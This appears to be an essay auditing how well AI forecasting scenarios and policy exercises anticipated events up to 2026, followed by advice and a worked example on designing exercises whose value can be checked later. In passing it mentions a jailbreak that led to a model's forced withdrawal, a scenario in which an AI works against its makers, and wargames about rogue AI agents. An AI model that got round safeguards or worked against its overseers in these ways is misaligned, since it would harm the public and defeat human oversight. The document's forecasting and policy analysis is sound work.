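OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In early 2026, Kokotajlo told Collier that billions of people regularly talked to chatbots. Astral Codex Ten notes that the United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that anyone could download and run, in January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later listed R1 and GPT-5 among the models that had not existed a year earlier.

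The race between American companies has stayed close. AI Futures Project put the lead at zero to two months in early 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that they are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company had to disable both for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to general use on 30 June, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations the government had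 approved.

In mathematics, AI's best results by the summer of 2026 were answers to problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, according to *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, with 63% solved completely and special cases solved for another 27%, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). On 20 November an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, which *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

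Ten days later Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay.

| Development | *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021) | *AI 2027* (April 2025) |
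|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's rapid adoption, 2022 | Central | Published too late |
| US chip export controls, 2022 | Mentioned | Published too late |
| Models trained to reason, 2024 | Central | Published too late |
| DeepSeek and strong open-weight models, 2025 | Absent | Published too late |
| Close race between US companies, 2025–26 | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models, June 2026 | Absent | Absent |
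| Wave of AI proofs in mathematics, 2026 | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic's delay of a training run, November 2026 | Absent | Central |

### What the marks hide

The 2021 essay raised all three developments up to 2024 but only one of the five after that. It mentions export controls only in half a sentence about a "full-on chip battle", so Kokotajlo and colleagues overstated its prediction when they later listed "sweeping AI chip export controls" among its successes. The essay also predicted that models would reason by writing notes to themselves, but expected this to work later than it did. In its scenario for 2024, these models lose track of what they are doing and produce gibberish, and developers don't concentrate on letting them run longer until 2025.

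A reader who believed the essay would have been more surprised by DeepSeek's R1 than someone who had read nothing. It describes chatbots built in China as generally less advanced than Western ones, and it depicts small companies relying on Google's models because building their own is too expensive. In a report dated January 2024, GO-Science imagined open-source developers learning to manage with fewer chips. But it did not publish the report until three months after R1 came out, so it gets no credit under the rule, though officials who saw the report earlier may have been better prepared.

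*AI 2027* is rated only "mentioned" on the close race because its leading company's rivals are three to nine months behind. A six-week delay uses up about 15% of a nine-month lead but about 70% of a two-month one. Players of Intelligence Rising were also poorly placed to discover how much a delay matters in a close race, because the standard version had only one team for an American company.

In June 2026 the government forced a model off the market because of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that Anthropic called narrow. By contrast, in *AI 2027*'s account of July 2027, an outside tester finds that a newly released model is alarmingly good at helping amateurs design a biological weapon. The government thinks terrorists who got hold of a copy might destroy civilisation, but the model stays on sale, partly because it strongly resists jailbreaks.

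The mark would change to "central" if the event were described more loosely, as "the government asserts control over a leading AI company". Such control is a major theme of *AI 2027*. Officials join OpenBrain's management in October 2027, and the White House draws up plans to seize the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals if America's lead is threatened. Neither description is wrong, so an audit like this can't support fine comparisons between scenarios.

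*AI 2027* is rated "central" for the training delay because the whole story is about whether to slow down. But its characters hesitate because a Chinese company is two months behind. Amodei, by contrast, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, which could leave Anthropic with more to fear from American rivals. The debate in the story is also prompted by evidence that the AI is working against its makers, whereas Anthropic acted without an incident.

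Exercises can also raise a possibility that their facilitators then discount. In Intelligence Rising, some groups paused development early, but facilitators thought these pauses were perhaps less realistic than the rest of the game. A player who accepted that judgement might have been more surprised by Anthropic's delay.

By November, though, the news was a better guide than any scenario. OpenAI had paused its training after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Steven Adler, who had played the AI in an *AI 2027* game, told Fortune (2026) that temporary slowdowns were "a good first step" but the industry needed predictable ones that outsiders could verify.

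### Are technical steps easier to foresee than political ones?

The audit doesn't show that the scenarios foresaw technical developments better than political ones. Of the two clearly technical developments, reasoning models were central to the 2021 essay, but both scenarios missed the mathematics. Of the two clearly political ones, the essay mentioned export controls, but both scenarios missed the withdrawal. Two of each is far too few to settle the question, but missing the mathematics counts heavily against the claim. *AI 2027* even explains that one method of self-improvement had already worked for years on tasks with answers that are easy to check, "like math and coding problems". It uses this to explain why AI would get so good at coding, but its story includes no wave of proofs.

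Epoch AI offers better evidence from a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most respondents were fairly junior, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
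| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well. They underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern by a factor of about three, so they didn't consistently expect too much or too little of AI.

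They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. In bits, the total surprise was

$$-\log_2 0.6 - \log_2 0.65 - \log_2 0.3 \approx 0.74 + 0.62 + 1.74 = 3.10.$$

Answering 50% to every question would have scored 3. The median forecasts did no better than that on these three questions, though three answers are weak evidence.

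Epoch AI suggests that people forecast real-world effects less accurately partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. This explanation fits the survey better than a division between technology and politics does. Revenue seems to be an exception because companies measure it, but the survey's starting figure was out of date and revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. *AI 2027*'s revenue figure for the leading company was much closer.

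So people forecast a measured trend fairly well as long as it continues. They have far less evidence to work from when a few officials can make a decision in days, as in June 2026, when a report from Amazon researchers led to the order. Even an accurate forecast of a trend can leave out its consequences. The forecasters in the survey were within a point of the right score on the maths test, but they weren't asked when AI would start solving famous open problems.

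### The cases against the five tests

The audit covers only surprise. The next table assesses the cases on all five tests, with the strength of the evidence in brackets. "Strong" means outsiders can check the entry in documents or measurements. "Moderate" means the facts are public but need some judgement, or the organisers supplied them. "Weak" means the entry depends on someone's recollection or on inference. "None known" means no effect is on the public record, though there may be unpublished ones.

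| Case | Accuracy | Surprise | Decision relevance | Uptake | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends | Late on AI, mixed on jobs (moderate) | Little, as it followed official interest (weak) | Wide official audience, no named decision (moderate) | None known for AI | None known |
| Asilomar panel | Poor on loss of control, but undated (weak) | Some, on malware and companion machines (weak) | Research priorities (moderate) | A Stanford study programme (moderate) | None known |
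| 2018 report on malicious uses | Right about phishing, wrong about robots (moderate) | Some, for AI researchers (weak) | Rules on publishing and access (moderate) | Possible, at OpenAI (weak) | None known |
| Intelligence Rising | Good on pace, poor on companies (weak) | Missed ChatGPT, doubted pauses (moderate) | Few players in office (moderate) | A documentary (strong) | Facilitators' impressions (weak) |
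| Military wargames | Drone result fits real incidents (moderate) | None known | When to use force (moderate) | None known | None known |
| *What 2026 looks like* | Good on technology, poor on propaganda (moderate) | Raised four of eight (moderate) | No named decision (moderate) | A sequel (strong), perhaps a job for its author (weak) | None known |
| British scenarios of 2023 | Too slow on capability (moderate) | Missed wide use of unsafe AI (moderate) | Tests of departments' policies (moderate) | New scenarios in 2026 (strong) | None known |
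| Ottawa workshop | Too early to judge | None known | Officials present, no named decision (moderate) | Cited in public argument (strong) | None known |
| CISA's exercises | Not forecasts | None known | A real reporting procedure (strong) | A playbook, planned beforehand (moderate) | None known |
| *AI 2027* | About 65% of its depicted pace in 2025 (moderate) | Raised two of four (moderate) | Whether to pause, but no named decision (moderate) | The vice president read it (strong), no changed decision known | One player's account (weak) |
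| RAND's Day After series | Right about rogue agents, wrong about severity (moderate) | Raised rogue agents months ahead (moderate) | Serving officials played (moderate) | Mostly RAND's own later work (moderate) | None known |

No entry for surprise is rated above moderate, because testing for surprise requires knowing what people expected before and after an exercise. The audit can show that an idea was written down, but not that readers took it seriously.

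### Accuracy and use

The rows show little evidence that being accurate made a scenario or exercise more likely to be used. *What 2026 looks like* has the best record of predicting technology, but few people outside AI safety had heard of it before much of it came true. *AI 2027* reached the vice president before anyone could check its predictions. CISA's exercises made no forecast but led to the most practical document.

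People have to decide whether to use a scenario years before they can know how accurate it is, so accuracy can affect use only through the author's reputation for earlier predictions. Such a reputation has played a part at least once. The introduction to *AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's earlier predictions "have held up well". Collier, who finds parts of the later story implausible, asked him how far the success of his 2021 essay should change her mind. He replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

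His reason was good. *AI 2027* covers a shorter period than the 2021 essay but predicts more technological change. The essay had to foresee the steps from models that predict text to agents that act. *AI 2027* adds AI that learns continuously, entirely new AI designs and an intelligence explosion. A good record on the earlier steps is evidence of careful reasoning, but much weaker evidence that the later steps will happen at all. Readers who trust *AI 2027* because of the essay are mostly relying on his general judgement.

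People may also use a scenario for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Scott Alexander's rewriting made *AI 2027* more engaging, but nobody has suggested that it improved the forecasts.

### Offices, tasks and paper trails

Exercises tied to a government office and a particular job left clearer evidence of what they changed than stories written for the public. CISA's staff had to write a playbook. GO-Science had to keep a set of scenarios up to date, and it published its changes. Exercise Cygnus, an older case, had 22 numbered lessons, so a public inquiry could count how many were unfinished.

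An official host isn't enough to ensure that government follows up. The office that supports Canada's cabinet hosted the Ottawa workshop, but the visible follow-up came mostly from outside government. RAND's participants included serving officials, but no government office had asked for the results. In both cases people with some power took part, but nobody had to do anything specific afterwards.

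The pattern is plausible but easy to overrate, since it rests on a handful of exercises. CISA had planned its playbook before the first exercise, so the clearest evidence of influence in the table comes from a task that would have produced a document anyway. Offices also keep records, which makes an exercise easier to evaluate but not more useful. If *AI 2027* persuaded five hundred people to change careers, the effect could be larger than the playbook's and still leave almost no evidence for an outsider to find.

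No exercise is publicly known to have influenced the events in the audit, including Anthropic's delay and the June withdrawal. Amodei gave security and alignment as the reasons for the delay. Several exercises had explored government control of AI companies or the choice between racing and waiting, so they were relevant to these decisions, but that doesn't show that the decision-makers had learned anything from an exercise.

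### What nobody measured

There is almost no evidence about what players learned from these exercises, only the impressions of facilitators who designed the game they were judging and one player's account of a single session. The best measurements of learning come from the forecasting tournament, which had a control group but wasn't about AI. Lin-Greenberg assigned officers at random, but he was studying how they make decisions, not what they learned.

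Even when a column is empty, officials who spend two hours discussing an AI emergency probably learn something, if only which questions they can't answer. But they might also leave with a false belief, such as that companies never pause.

Cost can't fully explain the gap. The survey of 421 forecasters recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter, and it collected numbers from everyone and written reasons from some. The revenue forecasts missed by a lot, and one possible explanation was that people had misread the question and forecast total revenue for the year instead of the yearly rate. Epoch AI checked the 33 written explanations. Nine clearly used the yearly rate, two clearly used the total and 22 were too vague to tell, so misreading probably wasn't the main cause. Most of the exercises in the table have no public record of what participants expected beforehand, so outsiders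 can't check in the same way why participants were surprised.

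## How to design an exercise that can be judged later

Recording what participants expect is fairly cheap, but organisers have to do it, like much of the other work, before anyone plays.

### What two reviews found missing

Military wargamers have had far more practice than AI researchers, but they still lose much of what they learn. According to *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, some of the Defense Department's wargame results go unrecorded and others never leave the organisation that ran the game. The department created a shared repository in 2015 but doesn't require most organisations to use it. Several wargaming officials had never heard of it, and others wrongly believed that it was no longer maintained. Organisations reported spending at least $279 million on wargames over five years, but the total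 is unknown because they aren't required to track it.

Officials also told GAO that a designer can steer a game towards a foregone conclusion and contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor. One military command suspected an aerospace company of using a wargame to promote systems it sold. Officials stressed that no single game should justify a major decision.

GAO examined how the Defense Department runs and records its wargames, but not whether they led to better decisions. Pentagon leaders began pushing for more wargames in 2015, and about five years later a wargamer complained in War on the Rocks that "we still don't know if the department's wargames are working".

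AI forecasts are also hard to judge, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody has a track record of predicting it. Outsiders have rarely tested the most influential forecasting models, and AI systems often get near-perfect scores on leading benchmarks within two years of the benchmarks' release.

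Sarma and colleagues make eight recommendations. They want officials to plan for a range of futures instead of a single date, to set triggers for reconsidering those plans, and to ask how a forecast would change under different policies. The other five are meant to improve the evidence: using a wider range of methods, testing forecasting models independently, continually updating tests of AI systems, speeding up monitoring, and having AI companies measure how far AI has automated their own research.

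Sarma and colleagues' review isn't systematic, and language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers then checked and revised. Despite its title, the review contains little advice on building a scenario or running an exercise. Its most useful suggestion for organisers is to ask conditional questions. An official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't know whether she could change that.

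### Before anyone plays

To be judged later, an exercise needs a decision, a person who will make it and a date. CISA's exercises, which were tied to a task, left clearer evidence of use than the Ottawa workshop or RAND's sessions, though these are only a few cases. Naming a decision takes little work, but it can mean an awkward conversation with a minister who may not want to admit that the question is open. Organisers who only want to explore ideas can say so beforehand and avoid looking later for a decision to take credit for.

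Participants should then write down how likely they think certain events are and what they would do about them. This guards against hindsight bias and takes about ten minutes, but it has to be done before the exercise starts. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment on working with an AI assistant, first measured beliefs after participants had finished one task. By then, the treatment group already had lower scores than the control group, apparently because the task had gone badly for them, so the study had no clean baseline.

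Small changes in a question's wording can also shift answers more than the exercise does. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Organisers therefore need to ask exactly the same questions before and after the exercise.

Asking players how much they learned is not enough to judge an exercise later. *AgentBnB* (2025) tested its cybersecurity tabletop game on four volunteers and surveyed them immediately afterwards. *AEGIS* (2026), a study of much larger cyber exercises, used a 12-item questionnaire whose main outcome was "perceived learning".

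The written probabilities also let organisers define a surprise in advance. They might announce that an event will count as a surprise if it happens and the median participant had given it less than a 10% chance. But this covers only events that somebody thought to ask about, and the worst surprises are usually events that nobody asked about. To identify those, organisers can name an outside panel that will later pick the ten most important events of the period without seeing participants' answers. Panel members will need a day or two of paid time.

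Organisers should also write a page listing the assumptions built into the rules, such as how fast AI improves and what counts as winning. They can then ask an outsider to predict the outcome from that page alone. If she gets it right, the players have added little. This test takes an afternoon and would have been useful for Intelligence Rising, whose rules favoured an AI race.

All of this can go into a dated public file. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports a study whose plan was registered before 749 Americans read a short briefing and judged whether news statements were true. The paper therefore had to disclose that the researchers forgot to include a planned attention check, and that it reports only one of two planned measures of people's explanations. An organiser who registers nothing can drop a disappointing measure without anyone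 noticing.

### While people play

In July 2026 CSIS ran a game in which members of Congress defended American transport networks against Red Kraken, an AI agent playing Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, including ports and logistics software, and needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It later attacked software that the Americans had left undefended.

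A single game can't demonstrate how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, although CSIS concluded that this one had. Under its rules, almost any sensible attacker would pile tokens onto a few targets and look for undefended ones. CSIS more usefully proposes varying conditions in later games, such as the amount of warning and how far private companies cooperate. If organisers vary only one condition at a time, they can learn what caused a result, as Lin-Greenberg did with drones and crewed planes.

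This requires at least twice as many runs. The Pentagon's special fund for wargames typically awards $200,000 to $500,000 at a time, so few sponsors would pay for eight large games. Two-hour sessions are much easier to repeat. AI players are cheaper still, though their games mostly show how the model tends to behave.

Organisers should also invite people who are likely to resist the expected result. If an exercise will probably end in a call to shut down computer systems, the players should include a hospital manager who would have to cancel surgeries. Intelligence Rising drew many of its players from people already worried about AI risk. However, GAO found that even the Defense Department has trouble finding people qualified to play an adversary. There is little direct evidence that sceptical players make results more accurate, but a conclusion that survives their objections is harder to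 dismiss.

At each decision, players should record what they chose, why, how confident they were and what would change their minds. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes something similar for a tabletop exercise that would compare three ways of analysing a suspected influence campaign, but it reports no results. Such a log would let readers of RAND's reports distinguish what players asked for from what analysts inferred. The log must be short enough to fill in during play, since Intelligence Rising's facilitators usually skipped their forms.

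### After everyone goes home

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* sets out a timetable that would also suit AI exercises. Governments would publish a report within three months of any civil emergency exercise, and within six months a plan listing the body responsible for each step, unless national security prevents it. The US Marine Corps has similarly planned to publish unclassified reports on its main wargames within 90 days.

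The report should include the rules, the briefings, the questions and the spread of answers, so that someone else can run the exercise again. It should also record who disagreed. A page of dissenting views from the Ottawa workshop would have made it harder to mistake the authors' opinions for the workshop's conclusions. Publication takes staff time and sometimes embarrasses the sponsor, which is one reason to agree to it before the results are in.

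Every recommendation needs an owner, but naming one isn't enough. GAO addressed each of its ten recommendations to a particular official, and the department agreed with all ten. GAO now lists three as implemented and seven as open, with no update from the department on those seven as of December 2025. The three implemented recommendations each concerned training within a single service (the Navy, the Air Force or the Space Force). None of the five department-wide recommendations is complete, and three of those could not start until another had finished. For example, officials planned first to study how the department manages knowledge, then to choose someone to keep a master calendar of wargames, and only then to require organisations to report their games.

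The department-wide tasks were probably also harder, so the waiting may not fully explain the difference. But the waiting is easy to avoid. Each recommendation should go to someone with the money and authority to begin alone.

Plans that depend on future events need a trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines when AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or when it has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Only the AI companies can measure the second, so AI could reach that threshold without the government knowing. Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on the circumstances. A trigger can avoid these problems by requiring a meeting within a few days and leaving the response open.

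Organisers should check what happened after six months and again after two years. At six months, most participants are still in their jobs and can answer the same questions again. After two years, owners have had time to change a budget or a rule, and forecasts can be checked against events. The checks take a few weeks of one person's time. People outside the Pentagon know that seven of GAO's recommendations were still open only because of this kind of follow-up.

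### A worked example: a warning at nine in the evening

*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) argues that governments should establish how they will make decisions about AI-enabled cyberattacks even though nobody knows when such capabilities will arrive. Suppose a government follows this advice, and its minister for cyber security has until the end of July 2027 to decide whether the duty director of the national cyber agency may order hospitals, banks and water companies to disconnect vulnerable systems for up to 48 hours. At present, four ministers must first agree to such an order.

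This decision suits an exercise because it depends on how people behave under pressure. An exercise would be little help in estimating how likely the attack is.

The agency recruits 120 officials and randomly assigns 80 of them to eight groups of ten. Each group plays for two hours. Four groups use the current rules, and the other four play a version in which the duty director already has the new authority. All eight receive the same list of exposed systems, because Shamir and colleagues found that officials without one could not decide what to protect first.

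In the exercise, an AI company calls at nine in the evening to say that its unreleased model can break into the remote-access software that most hospitals use. The company fears that criminals have a similar model, and a fix is three days away. Each group also handles another warning, which turns out to be a false alarm because the model can break into only an obsolete version of the software. Without the false alarm, the exercise would reward whichever group shut off remote access fastest. The groups get the two warnings in random order.

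The other 40 officials only read a four-page briefing containing the same facts. Everyone answers the same questions at the start, at the end and six months later.

| Baseline question | How the agency checks the answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is an AI-run cyberattack to close a hospital's emergency department for over 24 hours by 12 March 2029, with the new authority and without it? | Scores the forecast for whichever rule the minister adopts |
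| How likely is the government to order an AI company to withdraw a model by 12 September 2027? (This isn't in the story.) | Scores it on that date |
| If a company warned you tonight, whom would you call first? | Compares the answer with the duty rota |
| Would you advise the minister to create the authority, and what would change your mind? | Compares answers before and after |

The assumptions page has to state that the exercise will probably understate the delay under the present rules, because all four ministers are in the room during the game, whereas in real life one might be on a plane.

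If all four groups with the new authority disconnect the threatened systems sooner than all four groups without it, luck is an unlikely explanation. The chance of that split if the authority made no difference is

$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{4}} = \frac{1}{70} \approx 0.014.$$

Suppose, though, that three of the four groups with the authority also disconnect hospitals in the false alarm, compared with one of the other four. If the authority had no effect, 17 of the 70 possible assignments (24%) would still produce a split at least that lopsided in the same direction. The minister would have good evidence that the authority saves time but only weak evidence that it causes needless shutdowns. She might grant it for banks and test it again for hospitals.

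The exercise can detect only large differences in learning. People in the same group influence each other, so 80 players provide less information than 80 people answering separately. If a tenth of the variation in their answers comes from which group they were in, they count as about 42. The smallest difference from the briefing group that the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, is then

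$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{42} + \frac{1}{40}} \approx 0.62$$

standard deviations, which is a big effect for a two-hour session. One comparison in *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* would have needed 307 people in each group to detect the effect it observed. If the players do no better than the readers, the agency therefore can't conclude that the exercise taught them nothing extra. It can conclude that any benefit was probably not enormous, and that a briefing is much cheaper.

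The design takes about 240 hours of officials' time, including the questionnaires but not the agency's preparation. Recruiting 120 people is realistic. Shenk and colleagues report that RAND recruited 119 for its Viral Uplift exercises, though not all of them were officials.

The exercise ends on 12 March 2027, and the agency publishes its report by 12 June, before the minister decides. If government testers confirm that a model can break into three of the ten products on the exposure list without human help, the agency's director must meet the minister within five working days. He should run that test once before adopting it as a trigger, in case today's models already pass.

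On 12 September 2027 an auditor scores the forecasts that are due and repeats the questions. She also phones the agency unannounced one night and times how long the staff take to find the duty director. The second check is on 12 March 2029, when the outside panel picks its ten events.

### What the safeguards cost

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle to later review. Defense Department wargames are usually classified, and there can be good reasons for this. For example, an exercise about a real weakness in hospital software could show criminals where to look. But avoiding embarrassment is also a motive for secrecy. Officials told GAO that games run by a sponsor's own staff may be more prone to bias because an unflattering result would embarrass the sponsor. The organisers can give the full record to an auditor with a security clearance, publish the questions and overall results, and set a date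 for reconsidering whether to release the rest. Outsiders would still have to trust the auditor, but that is better than having to trust the organiser.

Vivid stories help persuade busy people to attend and help them remember what happened. They can also distort judgement, as in Tetlock's Canada exercise. The worked example can detect some of this distortion because players and readers receive the same facts. If only the players' estimate for a hospital attack jumps, playing the game probably caused it. If their estimate for the withdrawal of a model, which isn't in the story, rises just as much, the game may have made them more alarmed about AI in general. In either case, scoring the forecasts as they come due will show whether the change made the players more accurate.

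The agency could also have used its eight sessions to play eight sparse scenarios once each. That would have been better if it were deciding which abilities to fund, since capability-based planning compares needs across many kinds of crisis. But sparse scenarios rarely cover details such as who is on duty and whether the phone number works, which matter more for this decision. The risk with a single detailed scenario is that the new authority may look good only against that particular attack. One compromise is to use the last ten minutes for variations, such as an attack by a foreign state or a fix that is three weeks away. Writing a story in which the policy succeeds, as in scenario scrutiny, can also expose missing steps before 80 officials give up an afternoon.

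Officials may be less candid if they know that somebody will score their answers. Britain's Covid-19 inquiry collected documents about exercises held years earlier, and a cautious civil servant who expects the same might write 50% for every answer. Code numbers help, because the auditor can link each person's answers over time without publishing names. In a group of ten people with recognisable jobs, readers might still guess who wrote what, so the agency should publish only the combined answers of all 80 players. It should still name the owners of recommendations, who have agreed to be accountable. Some officials will still refuse to write down a number. They can play, but the agency should report how many refused, since the exercise may have changed their views the most.
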